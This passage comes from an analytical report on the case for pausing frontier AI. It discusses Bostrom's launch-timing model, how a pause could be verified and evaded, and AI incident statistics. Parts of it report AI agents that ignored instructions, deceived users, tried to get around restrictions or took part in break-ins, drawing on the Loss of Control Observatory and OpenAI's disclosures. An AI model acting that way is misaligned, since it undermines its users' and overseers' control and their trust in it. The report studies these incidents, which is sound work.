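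The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance that it goes badly. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if

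(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

This number is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching with never launching, while most supporters of a pause want a temporary one.

Bostrom therefore goes on to ask when to launch. Waiting costs lives, but safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year. The best waiting time is

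t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the formula gives zero or less, launching at once is best.

If the starting risk is 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then r is 0.105, the expression in square brackets is about 1.07, and the best wait is 8.1 months. The wait is short because the gain from safety work is only slightly larger than the loss from delay, even at the start. In a year of waiting, 2.5% of people die, and a launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss is about 2% of the population. A year of safety work lowers the risk of killing everyone by about two percentage points. After 8.1 months the gain no longer exceeds the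 loss, so the best time to launch under this model still carries an 18.6% risk of human extinction.

How long it is best to wait depends a good deal on how fast safety improves, as these results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show. The last column gives less weight to later years.

| Remaining risk removed each year | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 20% starting risk, future discounted at 3% a year |
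|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 9.5 months |

If safety work is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, most of the benefit arrives within a year. Long waits are generally best when the speed is in between. If alignment research is nearly hopeless, a long pause is best in this model only if the risk is also very high. For example, if the risk is 80% and safety work reduces it by 1% a year, the best wait is 14.3 years.

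Counting future people changes the answer far more. If they count as much as people alive now, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way first, because later generations can still enjoy the benefits of a delayed launch. If m₀ in the formula is that chance, at an invented 0.1% a year, m₁ is zero, and the 20% risk and 10% progress stay the same, the best wait rises from 8 months to 29 years, and the risk at launch is below 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also took humanity's standpoint and found that gambling on a risk of a few per cent could be rational, while selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, if all future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years.

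Bostrom's 2026 paper allows for some pauses. A more detailed version of its model assumes that safety work goes fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, when researchers can study the system itself. Under that assumption, the best course is often to move quickly to that point and then stop for some months or a few years before full deployment. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom also wrote that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered.

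Supporters of a pause can add that some of the medical benefit may not need superintelligence. Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold. Bostrom grants that the best launch date might be 50 years away if people could foresee a breakthrough against ageing by other means, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. No one has measured g either, just as no one has estimated p₁, and the value of g can change the answer from "launch at once" to waiting several years.

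### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the danger is of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a new AI method changes little until companies build products with it, people adopt the products and organisations rearrange their work, all of which takes time. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

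Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's large effects will take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. They favour building resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it) and doing research to reduce uncertainty. They think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argued similarly against Anthropic's June proposal, disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

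The essay's warning that benchmarks exaggerate practical usefulness fits METR's finding that models do worse where success is hard to check. But its claim that risk arises mainly from deployment has held up badly, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test environment. Adoption inside the AI companies has also been quick, with Claude writing most of Anthropic's code.

Supporters of a pause reply that resilience works when people can recover from a harm, and they worry mainly about harms that allow no recovery. They could also point out, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that regulation is one reason adoption is slow in medicine and other high-stakes fields. The essay's reassurance therefore depends partly on rules that restrain AI, though those rules cover its use and a pause would restrict its development.

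### A temporary pause that nobody ends

Matthew Barnett made this objection in the same 2023 debate, in an essay that Belrose recommends. Barnett was unsure about a brief pause, but he estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite one, in which legal restrictions delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

Governments might pass such a ban openly, or regulate so strictly that nobody can build anything. They might also extend a pause that began as temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974. Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended like Germany's because people would demand proof of safety before resuming, and nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. Overhang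 makes an extension more likely because a longer pause means a larger jump when it ends, which gives governments more reason to put off ending it.

Bostrom describes another way this could happen. Officials who control a launch date could keep postponing it for decades, like a swimmer who dreads cold water and decides each day to go in tomorrow. The risk is greater if a single international body makes the decision and no competitor is pressing it to launch.

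PauseAI answers that supporters should state in advance when development may resume, and that only the largest general models would have to stop. It would let development resume once building "provably safe AI" becomes possible, a standard that Barnett thinks could take decades or centuries to meet. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, some supporters accepted this, saying that nobody should build a system until someone can show it is safe, however long that takes. They may be right if p₀ is high enough, but then they are defending an indefinite moratorium and should count all of its downsides. A security pause avoids this problem because an auditor can check whether a company has met a security standard.

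### Who gains from a halt

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to control. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's main parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and a speed limit on self-improvement. Large companies can afford these measures more easily than small ones, and they would supply much of the expertise behind the rules.

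Sacks had already told the companies in September to slow down on their own. He preferred product liability to government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Some people who favor limits are also suspicious of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes limits on the race but does not want Anthropic's chief executive to set the pace, noting that the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

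In reply, Amodei has rejected the choice between regulation that concentrates power in a few companies and no regulation at all, since many people see regulation as a way to constrain corporate power. Lawfare noted that he repeatedly asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

The charge applies to some proposals more than others. A licensing system lets the leaders continue but raises costs for their followers. A halt at a fixed level of capability stops the leaders first and lets followers catch up, which PauseAI lists as a possible drawback. Leaders might still profit for a while, because they could keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones.

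The EU's strict liability rules start on 9 December and should encourage companies to prevent ordinary harms. But liability is less useful against a catastrophe, because courts award damages after the harm is done and no company could pay for harm on that scale. A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is right, but they are a good reason to have someone else write it.

### Any pause, or a bad one

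Two of these objections would apply even to a perfectly designed pause. Delay does some harm however well governments manage it, and no pause is worth much if the danger is small. The others depend on how the pause is designed. Overhang is mostly a problem for long pauses that don't cover hardware, and regulatory capture is mostly a problem when the leading companies write the rules.

Belrose gives the most weight to the difference between an ideal pause and the one real governments would enact. Belrose expects that if only some Western countries paused, the researchers least worried about safety would work for laboratories elsewhere, illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad, and legal ones would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Safety researchers might need official permission for experiments. Belrose would also oppose a global pause, because of the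 powers a government would need to enforce it.

Many supporters of a pause also worry about partial pauses. *We're not ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors a worldwide pause now, including on hardware, but is "more uncertain" about a partial one. PauseAI admits that a political compromise could be worse than no pause, for example if it let a less careful country get ahead. It proposes an international treaty, whose success depends on whether China would join and whether anyone could check compliance.

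Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause alone and use its lead for extra precautions, because this requires no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks the lead is only a few months, so the pause could not last much longer than that.

These objections are weakest against a short pause that starts while there are capable models to study, covers data centres and automated research, and ends on conditions that an outsider can check. Such a pause would fit Christiano's case for better security. It would not satisfy Krueger, who wants an open-ended halt, and nearly every objection here applies in full to that.

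## Could a pause be verified and enforced?

Inspectors could probably confirm today that no very large training run was under way at a known data centre. They would find it much harder to rule out a hidden data centre of moderate size, or to stop a company improving its models through small experiments and internal use. A pause on only the largest runs would be the easiest to check, but it would still allow much of the automated research that worries supporters of a pause.

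*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed designs for a pause, a draft treaty led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

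### What inspectors would have to observe

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24, so the ban would apply to training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed.

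Nobody can see a FLOP total from outside a building. Inspectors would have to infer it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, with electricity use as a cross-check. The usual unit is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Under the draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level:

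10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 2 × 10^15 per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

Reinforcement learning on an existing model needs no new large training run, and internal use, such as agents doing AI research, may involve no training at all. Chip counts and power readings can show that a company is using its computers, but not what it is using them for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work. In August 2025 they could treat checks on existing models as less pressing, because models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models are now capable enough to do so.

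### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Chips sold before the registry began; smuggled chips |
| Satellite images and power records | Data centres above about 10 megawatts (MW) | Smaller or disguised sites |
| Reporting above a compute threshold | Runs that developers declare | Secret runs, and runs split into smaller pieces |
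| On-site inspection | Banned work at a declared site | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Verification built into chips | Banned work on a chip, without an inspector present | Older chips; owners who defeat the mechanism |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects, even ones with little hardware | Small, loyal teams |

A registry suits new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

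Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, according to which there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and the owners of 4.5 million have not been traced individually. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. Some chips also seem to get past existing export controls. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on December 3, 2026*, an AFP reporter cited a senior US lawmaker as saying that Nvidia's chief executive had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China. The ministry said it was not familiar with the specifics.

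Satellites can find large data centres. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, but it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater on the scale that frontier training needs.

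How much a hidden site matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would need more than three years to reach. Satellites could therefore do a lot to support a ban at 10^27 but very little, on their own, to support one at 10^24.

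Inspectors have more evidence to check at declared sites. The draft treaty makes developers submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they can have declared work rerun later to see whether the results match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a developer could evade such rules by splitting a large run across several innocuous data centres, or a government could disguise training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model.

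Slower connections between chips would make it harder to disguise training as inference, because training by 2025 methods needs far more bandwidth than inference. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts at tasks, which is itself inference.

Chips that reported or limited their own work would reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues doubt that current mechanisms are secure, and cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ones that could withstand a competent state cheating in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are fairly optimistic about verification in the long run. They describe six largely independent layers, including chip features, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, but say that these still need significant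 research. A newer design, described in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), monitors the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. It does not check whether the declared work is allowed.

Until such tools are ready, the draft's fallback is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. That is reliable, but it would take existing AI services offline.

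### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold is a proxy for capability, and the proxy gets worse every year. Better algorithms and data have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of about three a year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Suppose a dangerous capability takes exactly 10^24 FLOP when the treaty begins, and this trend continues:

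| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

In the fifth year, the computation needed for the capability falls below the draft's 10^22 threshold for monitoring, and anyone with 16 H100s could produce it without telling the inspectors. The cost falls faster than the table suggests, because computing power also gets cheaper. At the rate Belrose assumed for hardware, the cost of the same capability would fall by a factor of about four each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2.

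Governments could keep lowering the limits, but not for long. If the 16-chip limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach a single H100 after about two and a half years and then start to cover ordinary computers.

Openly downloadable models weaken the threshold in another way. Anyone who starts from such a model benefits from the computation its developer used, but the threshold counts only the computation they add. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many of them. Nobody can recall those copies. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP for further training, but an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach that cap in about ten weeks. Every strong open model released before a pause begins makes the pause less effective.

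Scher and colleagues conclude that a lasting halt must also ban research that makes training more efficient. This is the hardest part to verify. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models were developed with less computing power than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find clusters that small. Cheating would still be harder than this suggests, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and testing them at scale takes more chips. He also guesses that a legal ban would reduce research effort to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

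### The surveillance objection

Max Hodak, a cofounder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, was on the same DealBook panel as Hendrycks. Constantin reported that Hodak said enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Some of the published proposals support his claim. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a research ban, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie-detector tests, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a secret project. He warns that some may prove undesirable. The measures would mainly affect the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance the frontier, so most of the public would notice little at first. But AI systems may soon do most of this research, and inspectors would then have to look for copies of software, some of them on consumer hardware.

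Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a treaty like theirs, but argue that the present course is worse for freedom because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a reason for people who share their forecast to accept some surveillance, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away. They also say that monitoring consumer computers would not be morally desirable, even if it were possible.

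Enforcing a ban on the largest training runs would require inspecting large data centres, but not watching private citizens. A 2023 estimate quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer a pause lasts, because the smallest dangerous computing cluster keeps shrinking. It applies most strongly to a ban on research.

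### Lessons from arms control

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that states can agree to such measures, but don't show that the measures would work for AI.

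The comparison with arms control fails in several places. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray lorries leaving a factory, whereas a data centre's power use and network traffic give only clues about what its chips are computing. The draft cites a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits, but a bomb of that size is no more destructive now than it was then, while 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a more capable model every year. Scher adds that AI research seems harder to detect than secret weapons programmes were, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few of them.

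An AI treaty might also have to succeed more completely than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. Most people credit that treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb. If one superintelligence could end human control, a similar record for an AI treaty would be a failure. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

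To stop a violation once it is detected, the draft treaty relies on sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offender's project. These are much easier to use against a small country than against China or the United States. The treaty's council begins with only those two members and acts by consensus, so either could probably block a collective response to its own cheating. Because the draft lets countries keep their chips, a government that withdrew could start a banned run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen that delay to a decade or more, but people would lose the services that existing models provide.

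### Whether China would join

On 6 December 2026 Amodei said that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He would support a "truly global, verifiable pause", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He called the chances of one "very low", especially of a lasting one, but added that "we should try". AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that he thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He considered a slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would restrict China through security and export controls and China would limit its own AI because of the threat to Communist Party rule.

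At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on December 8, 2026*, a Bloomberg reporter asked whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not say yes or no. She said that the ministry had noted the remarks, that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, and that China supported cooperation through the United Nations and other multilateral bodies. Her colleague Guo Jiakun had said much the same in September, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The day before that statement, Guo had responded more sharply to a question about the calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk, warning against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

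Amodei's position makes agreement harder in one respect. According to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026), he wants China's cooperation and also wants the US to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The draft treaty uses access to chips as a reward for joining, since only member countries may buy them, under supervision. If the US keeps its restrictions whatever China does, China has less reason to let American inspectors into its data centres.

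The US and Chinese governments have little trust in each other. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026*, Mao said that China was "gravely concerned" by a report that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead, and accused US intelligence agencies of stealing trade secrets. President Trump has rejected calls for a pause, saying it would give China an edge.

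A pause by the United States alone would not require inspecting China, but in 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that it might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries that was not enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up.

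## Are AI incidents becoming rarer?

Recorded AI incidents are rising in each of the main public counts. The number per unit of use probably fell between 2023 and 2025, but the figures behind that finding are rough and end before the agent break-ins of 2026.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) reports the database's totals as 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The annual total grew by a factor of 2.4 in two years.

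Most entries begin as news stories, which anyone can submit. Human editors then decide whether AI played a large enough part for the story to be included. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses this database as its main source on incidents. It rates the records as reliable, but warns that editing by hand is slow and that the coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The database also covers much more than frontier models, including robotaxis, facial recognition and deepfake scams.

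The count has kept growing in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 148 entries from May to July, compared with 101 in Atherton's autumn 2025 roundup, 108 in the winter roundup and 109 in the spring. By mid-November the newest entry was number 1828, about 210 higher than at the end of July.

These batches are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, as Atherton warns. Editors add incidents when they get to them, sometimes years later, and one of this summer's additions concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in 2021. At least 15 of the 148 entries, about a tenth, come from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of faked videos around its election and then searched the local press for older cases.

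The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has broader coverage. It relies on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software then labels each event. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, the highest monthly total up to then, with a six-month average of 326.

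The monitor's running total rose from about 18,100 in the OECD's early October figures to about 18,935 some five weeks later. This total is not comparable with the monthly incident counts because it also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. In one November week, the hazards included Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, so figures from before and after the change may not be comparable.

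On the same page, the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because this rate is measured against press coverage, it would also fall if journalists wrote twice as many stories about AI companies' earnings, even if nothing became safer.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has recorded the sharpest recent rise. It collects public posts on X from people whose AI agents ignored instructions, deceived them or tried to get around restrictions. It found more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The observatory cautions that its numbers depend on how many people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging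 Face break-in in July, which may have made people more willing to post.

AI companies know of far more cases than any of these databases contain. In late September, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) described investigations at the leading developers. Marcus (2026), relaying the original Axios report in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, writes that most of those incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Still, if only a tenth of 20,000 such cases counted as near harms, they would outnumber everything in the AI Incident Database. Williams and Scurrell call the published counts severe underestimates because disclosure is bad for business and the law requires reports only above high thresholds.

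### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July report on how insurers could cover AI agents, is the most thorough public attempt to measure incidents relative to use. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that did the analysis. The company benefits if insurers come to see AI agents as an insurable risk, but also if customers think the risk is large enough to need cover, so its interest doesn't clearly favour either result.

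The company wanted a measure for AI like road deaths per mile driven. No single source provides one, so it built an index of incidents and an index of use, both covering 2023 to 2025.

| Index | Series | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AI Incident Database | Only entries on generative or frontier AI |
| Incidents | OpenAI's disclosures | User notices and moderation actions reported under EU law; content reported to a US child-protection centre |
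| Incidents | Anthropic's disclosures | Banned accounts; content reported to the same centre |
| Incidents | Lawsuits | 173 suits over generative or frontier AI, mostly in the US |
| Use | Google Gemini | Monthly users |
| Use | ChatGPT | Weekly users |
| Use | ChatGPT messages | Daily number; no figure for 2023 |
| Use | Tokens | Pieces of text and other data that models process, across providers |
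| Use | Business spending on model access | Counted twice, to balance the consumer series |

Users, lawsuits and dollars can't be added together, so the company divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results. A series that tripled from 20 to 60 therefore counts as much as one that tripled from 20 million to 60 million, and the 173 lawsuits carry as much weight as OpenAI's whole moderation record.

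On average the incident index doubled each year, while the usage index grew by 350% a year. Growth of 350% means multiplying by 4.5, so over two years:

incidents: 2 × 2 = 4

use: 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 20

incidents ÷ use: 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2

The ratio of incidents to use therefore fell by about 80%. More precisely, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and use by a factor of 19.26, which leaves the ratio at 19.6% of its 2023 level. This percentage can't be converted into incidents per million messages or per user, because the indices record only growth. Trout and colleagues say they are not estimating an absolute rate.

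### How far the result can be trusted

The company recalculated the ratio leaving out each series in turn, then each pair. With one series left out, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% of its 2023 level (without ChatGPT users) to 30.9% (without the AI Incident Database). The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations.

The exception came from dropping both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which leaves only what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about themselves and makes the ratio rise sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to missing data, and they are probably right. The OpenAI series is incomplete for 2023, and Anthropic's has no usable starting value because the company published no figures for bans that year and reported no content to the child-protection centre. Still, the two-year fall depends on press reports and lawsuits. Leaving series out shows whether one of them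 is driving the result, but it cannot correct a fault they share, such as a growing number of unreported incidents.

One comparison uses figures from a single company's product and shows a much smaller decline. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8. Actions and reports per message fell by 12.5%, whereas the combined ratio fell by more than half in an average year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI got better at detecting violations, which would hide some of the improvement. The steepest fall, to 8.7% of the 2023 level, comes from dividing publicly reported incidents by business spending on model access, which grew 25-fold. But most incidents in the index involve consumers, so few have much to do with that spending.

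Trout and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in their report. Three yearly figures are too few for a statistical test of the trend. The incident index combines harm that happened, misuse that a company stopped, and allegations that a court has yet to judge. Some of the lawsuits concern copyright in training data rather than failures in use. Consumer figures dominate the usage index, although the report is mainly about business agents. Businesses also have good reason to keep their failures quiet. Trout and colleagues conclude that use is growing substantially faster than incidents, and call the result "directional but not definitive", which seems about right.

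They also doubt that better models explain the whole decline, and suggest that users and businesses have been learning where the systems work reliably. A lawyer who stops asking a chatbot for case citations lowers the incident rate without any change to the model. This makes AI use safer, but because it depends on what users have learned, it may not carry over to people who start using AI next year or to a model with unfamiliar abilities. A falling rate can therefore be good evidence about familiar uses but weak evidence about the next frontier model.

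### Fewer incidents, fewer per use, fewer severe ones, less risk

People often treat these four claims as one, but the figures support them to very different degrees.

The available evidence suggests that AI incidents are not becoming rarer. Incident databases show a rise, though more press attention could explain part of it. A business survey in Stanford HAI's report doesn't depend on press coverage, and it also shows no fall. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

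There is reasonable evidence that recorded incidents per use of AI in general fell from 2023 to 2025. The size of the fall is uncertain, and the result may not apply to agents that act on their own. Nobody has published the same ratio for 2026. The AI Incident Database grew about 1.8 times as fast from August to mid-November 2026 as it had from August to October 2025. If AI use grew by more than 1.8 times, the rate based on this database would still be falling, but Atherton's warning about reading trends into new entries applies here too.

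There is no good evidence of fewer severe incidents. In the ratio, a banned account and a lawsuit over a death count equally. Researchers at MIT use language models to grade the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a check of how consistently people can do the same job. Two experts graded ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If experts differ this much, a modest trend in severe incidents would be hard to distinguish from a difference in judgement.

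The little recent evidence there is suggests that severe incidents are becoming more common. The Loss of Control Observatory found that both the number of cases and the share with serious consequences had grown, as InternetUA also reported. Severe cases can also take a long time to come to light. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving its agents, including two it rated "critical" that it had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A count of severe incidents for the most recent months is therefore likely to be too low.

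The figures do not support the claim that risk has fallen. The ratio fell, but the incident index nearly quadrupled, so total harm would have stayed level only if the average incident had become about 73% less harmful. Trout and colleagues did not measure average harm, but they think the worst incidents are getting worse.

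## How can exposure and reporting make the figures fall?

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = reporting propensity × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

Reporting propensity is the share of incidents that somebody notices and records. Only harm per unit of exposure measures how dangerous each use is. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates it from exposure and reporting propensity to judge whether a particular harm is rising or falling. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with methods from epidemiology, where case counts are usually late and incomplete.

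Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give AI agents 10 million tasks, that 8 in every million go wrong, and that half of the failures reach a database. The database then lists 40 incidents. A change in any one of the three numbers can halve that count:

| | Reporting propensity | Exposure | Harm per million tasks | Recorded incidents | Recorded rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10 million tasks | 8 | 40 | 4 |
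| People report less | 25% | 10 million tasks | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| People use AI less | 50% | 5 million tasks | 8 | 20 | 4 |
| AI becomes safer | 50% | 10 million tasks | 4 | 20 | 2 |

If incidents fall only because people use AI less, dividing by exposure correctly shows that AI has become no safer. But the rate halves to 2 per million whether the agents make half as many mistakes or people report half as many.

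The same arithmetic applies to the 80% fall in incidents relative to use that Trout and colleagues found. If the share of incidents recorded halved between 2023 and 2025, the true fall was about 61%. Underreporting could explain the whole fall only if that share dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level, which seems unlikely in two years. This assumes that Trout and colleagues measured exposure correctly.

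### Which unit of use to count

Trout and colleagues' index of use grew 19-fold. It would have grown 15-fold without the figures for Gemini users and 34-fold without those for ChatGPT users. The units give different results because each can grow faster or more slowly than the opportunities for harm.

| Unit | Why it may grow too fast | Why it may grow too slowly |
|---|---|---|
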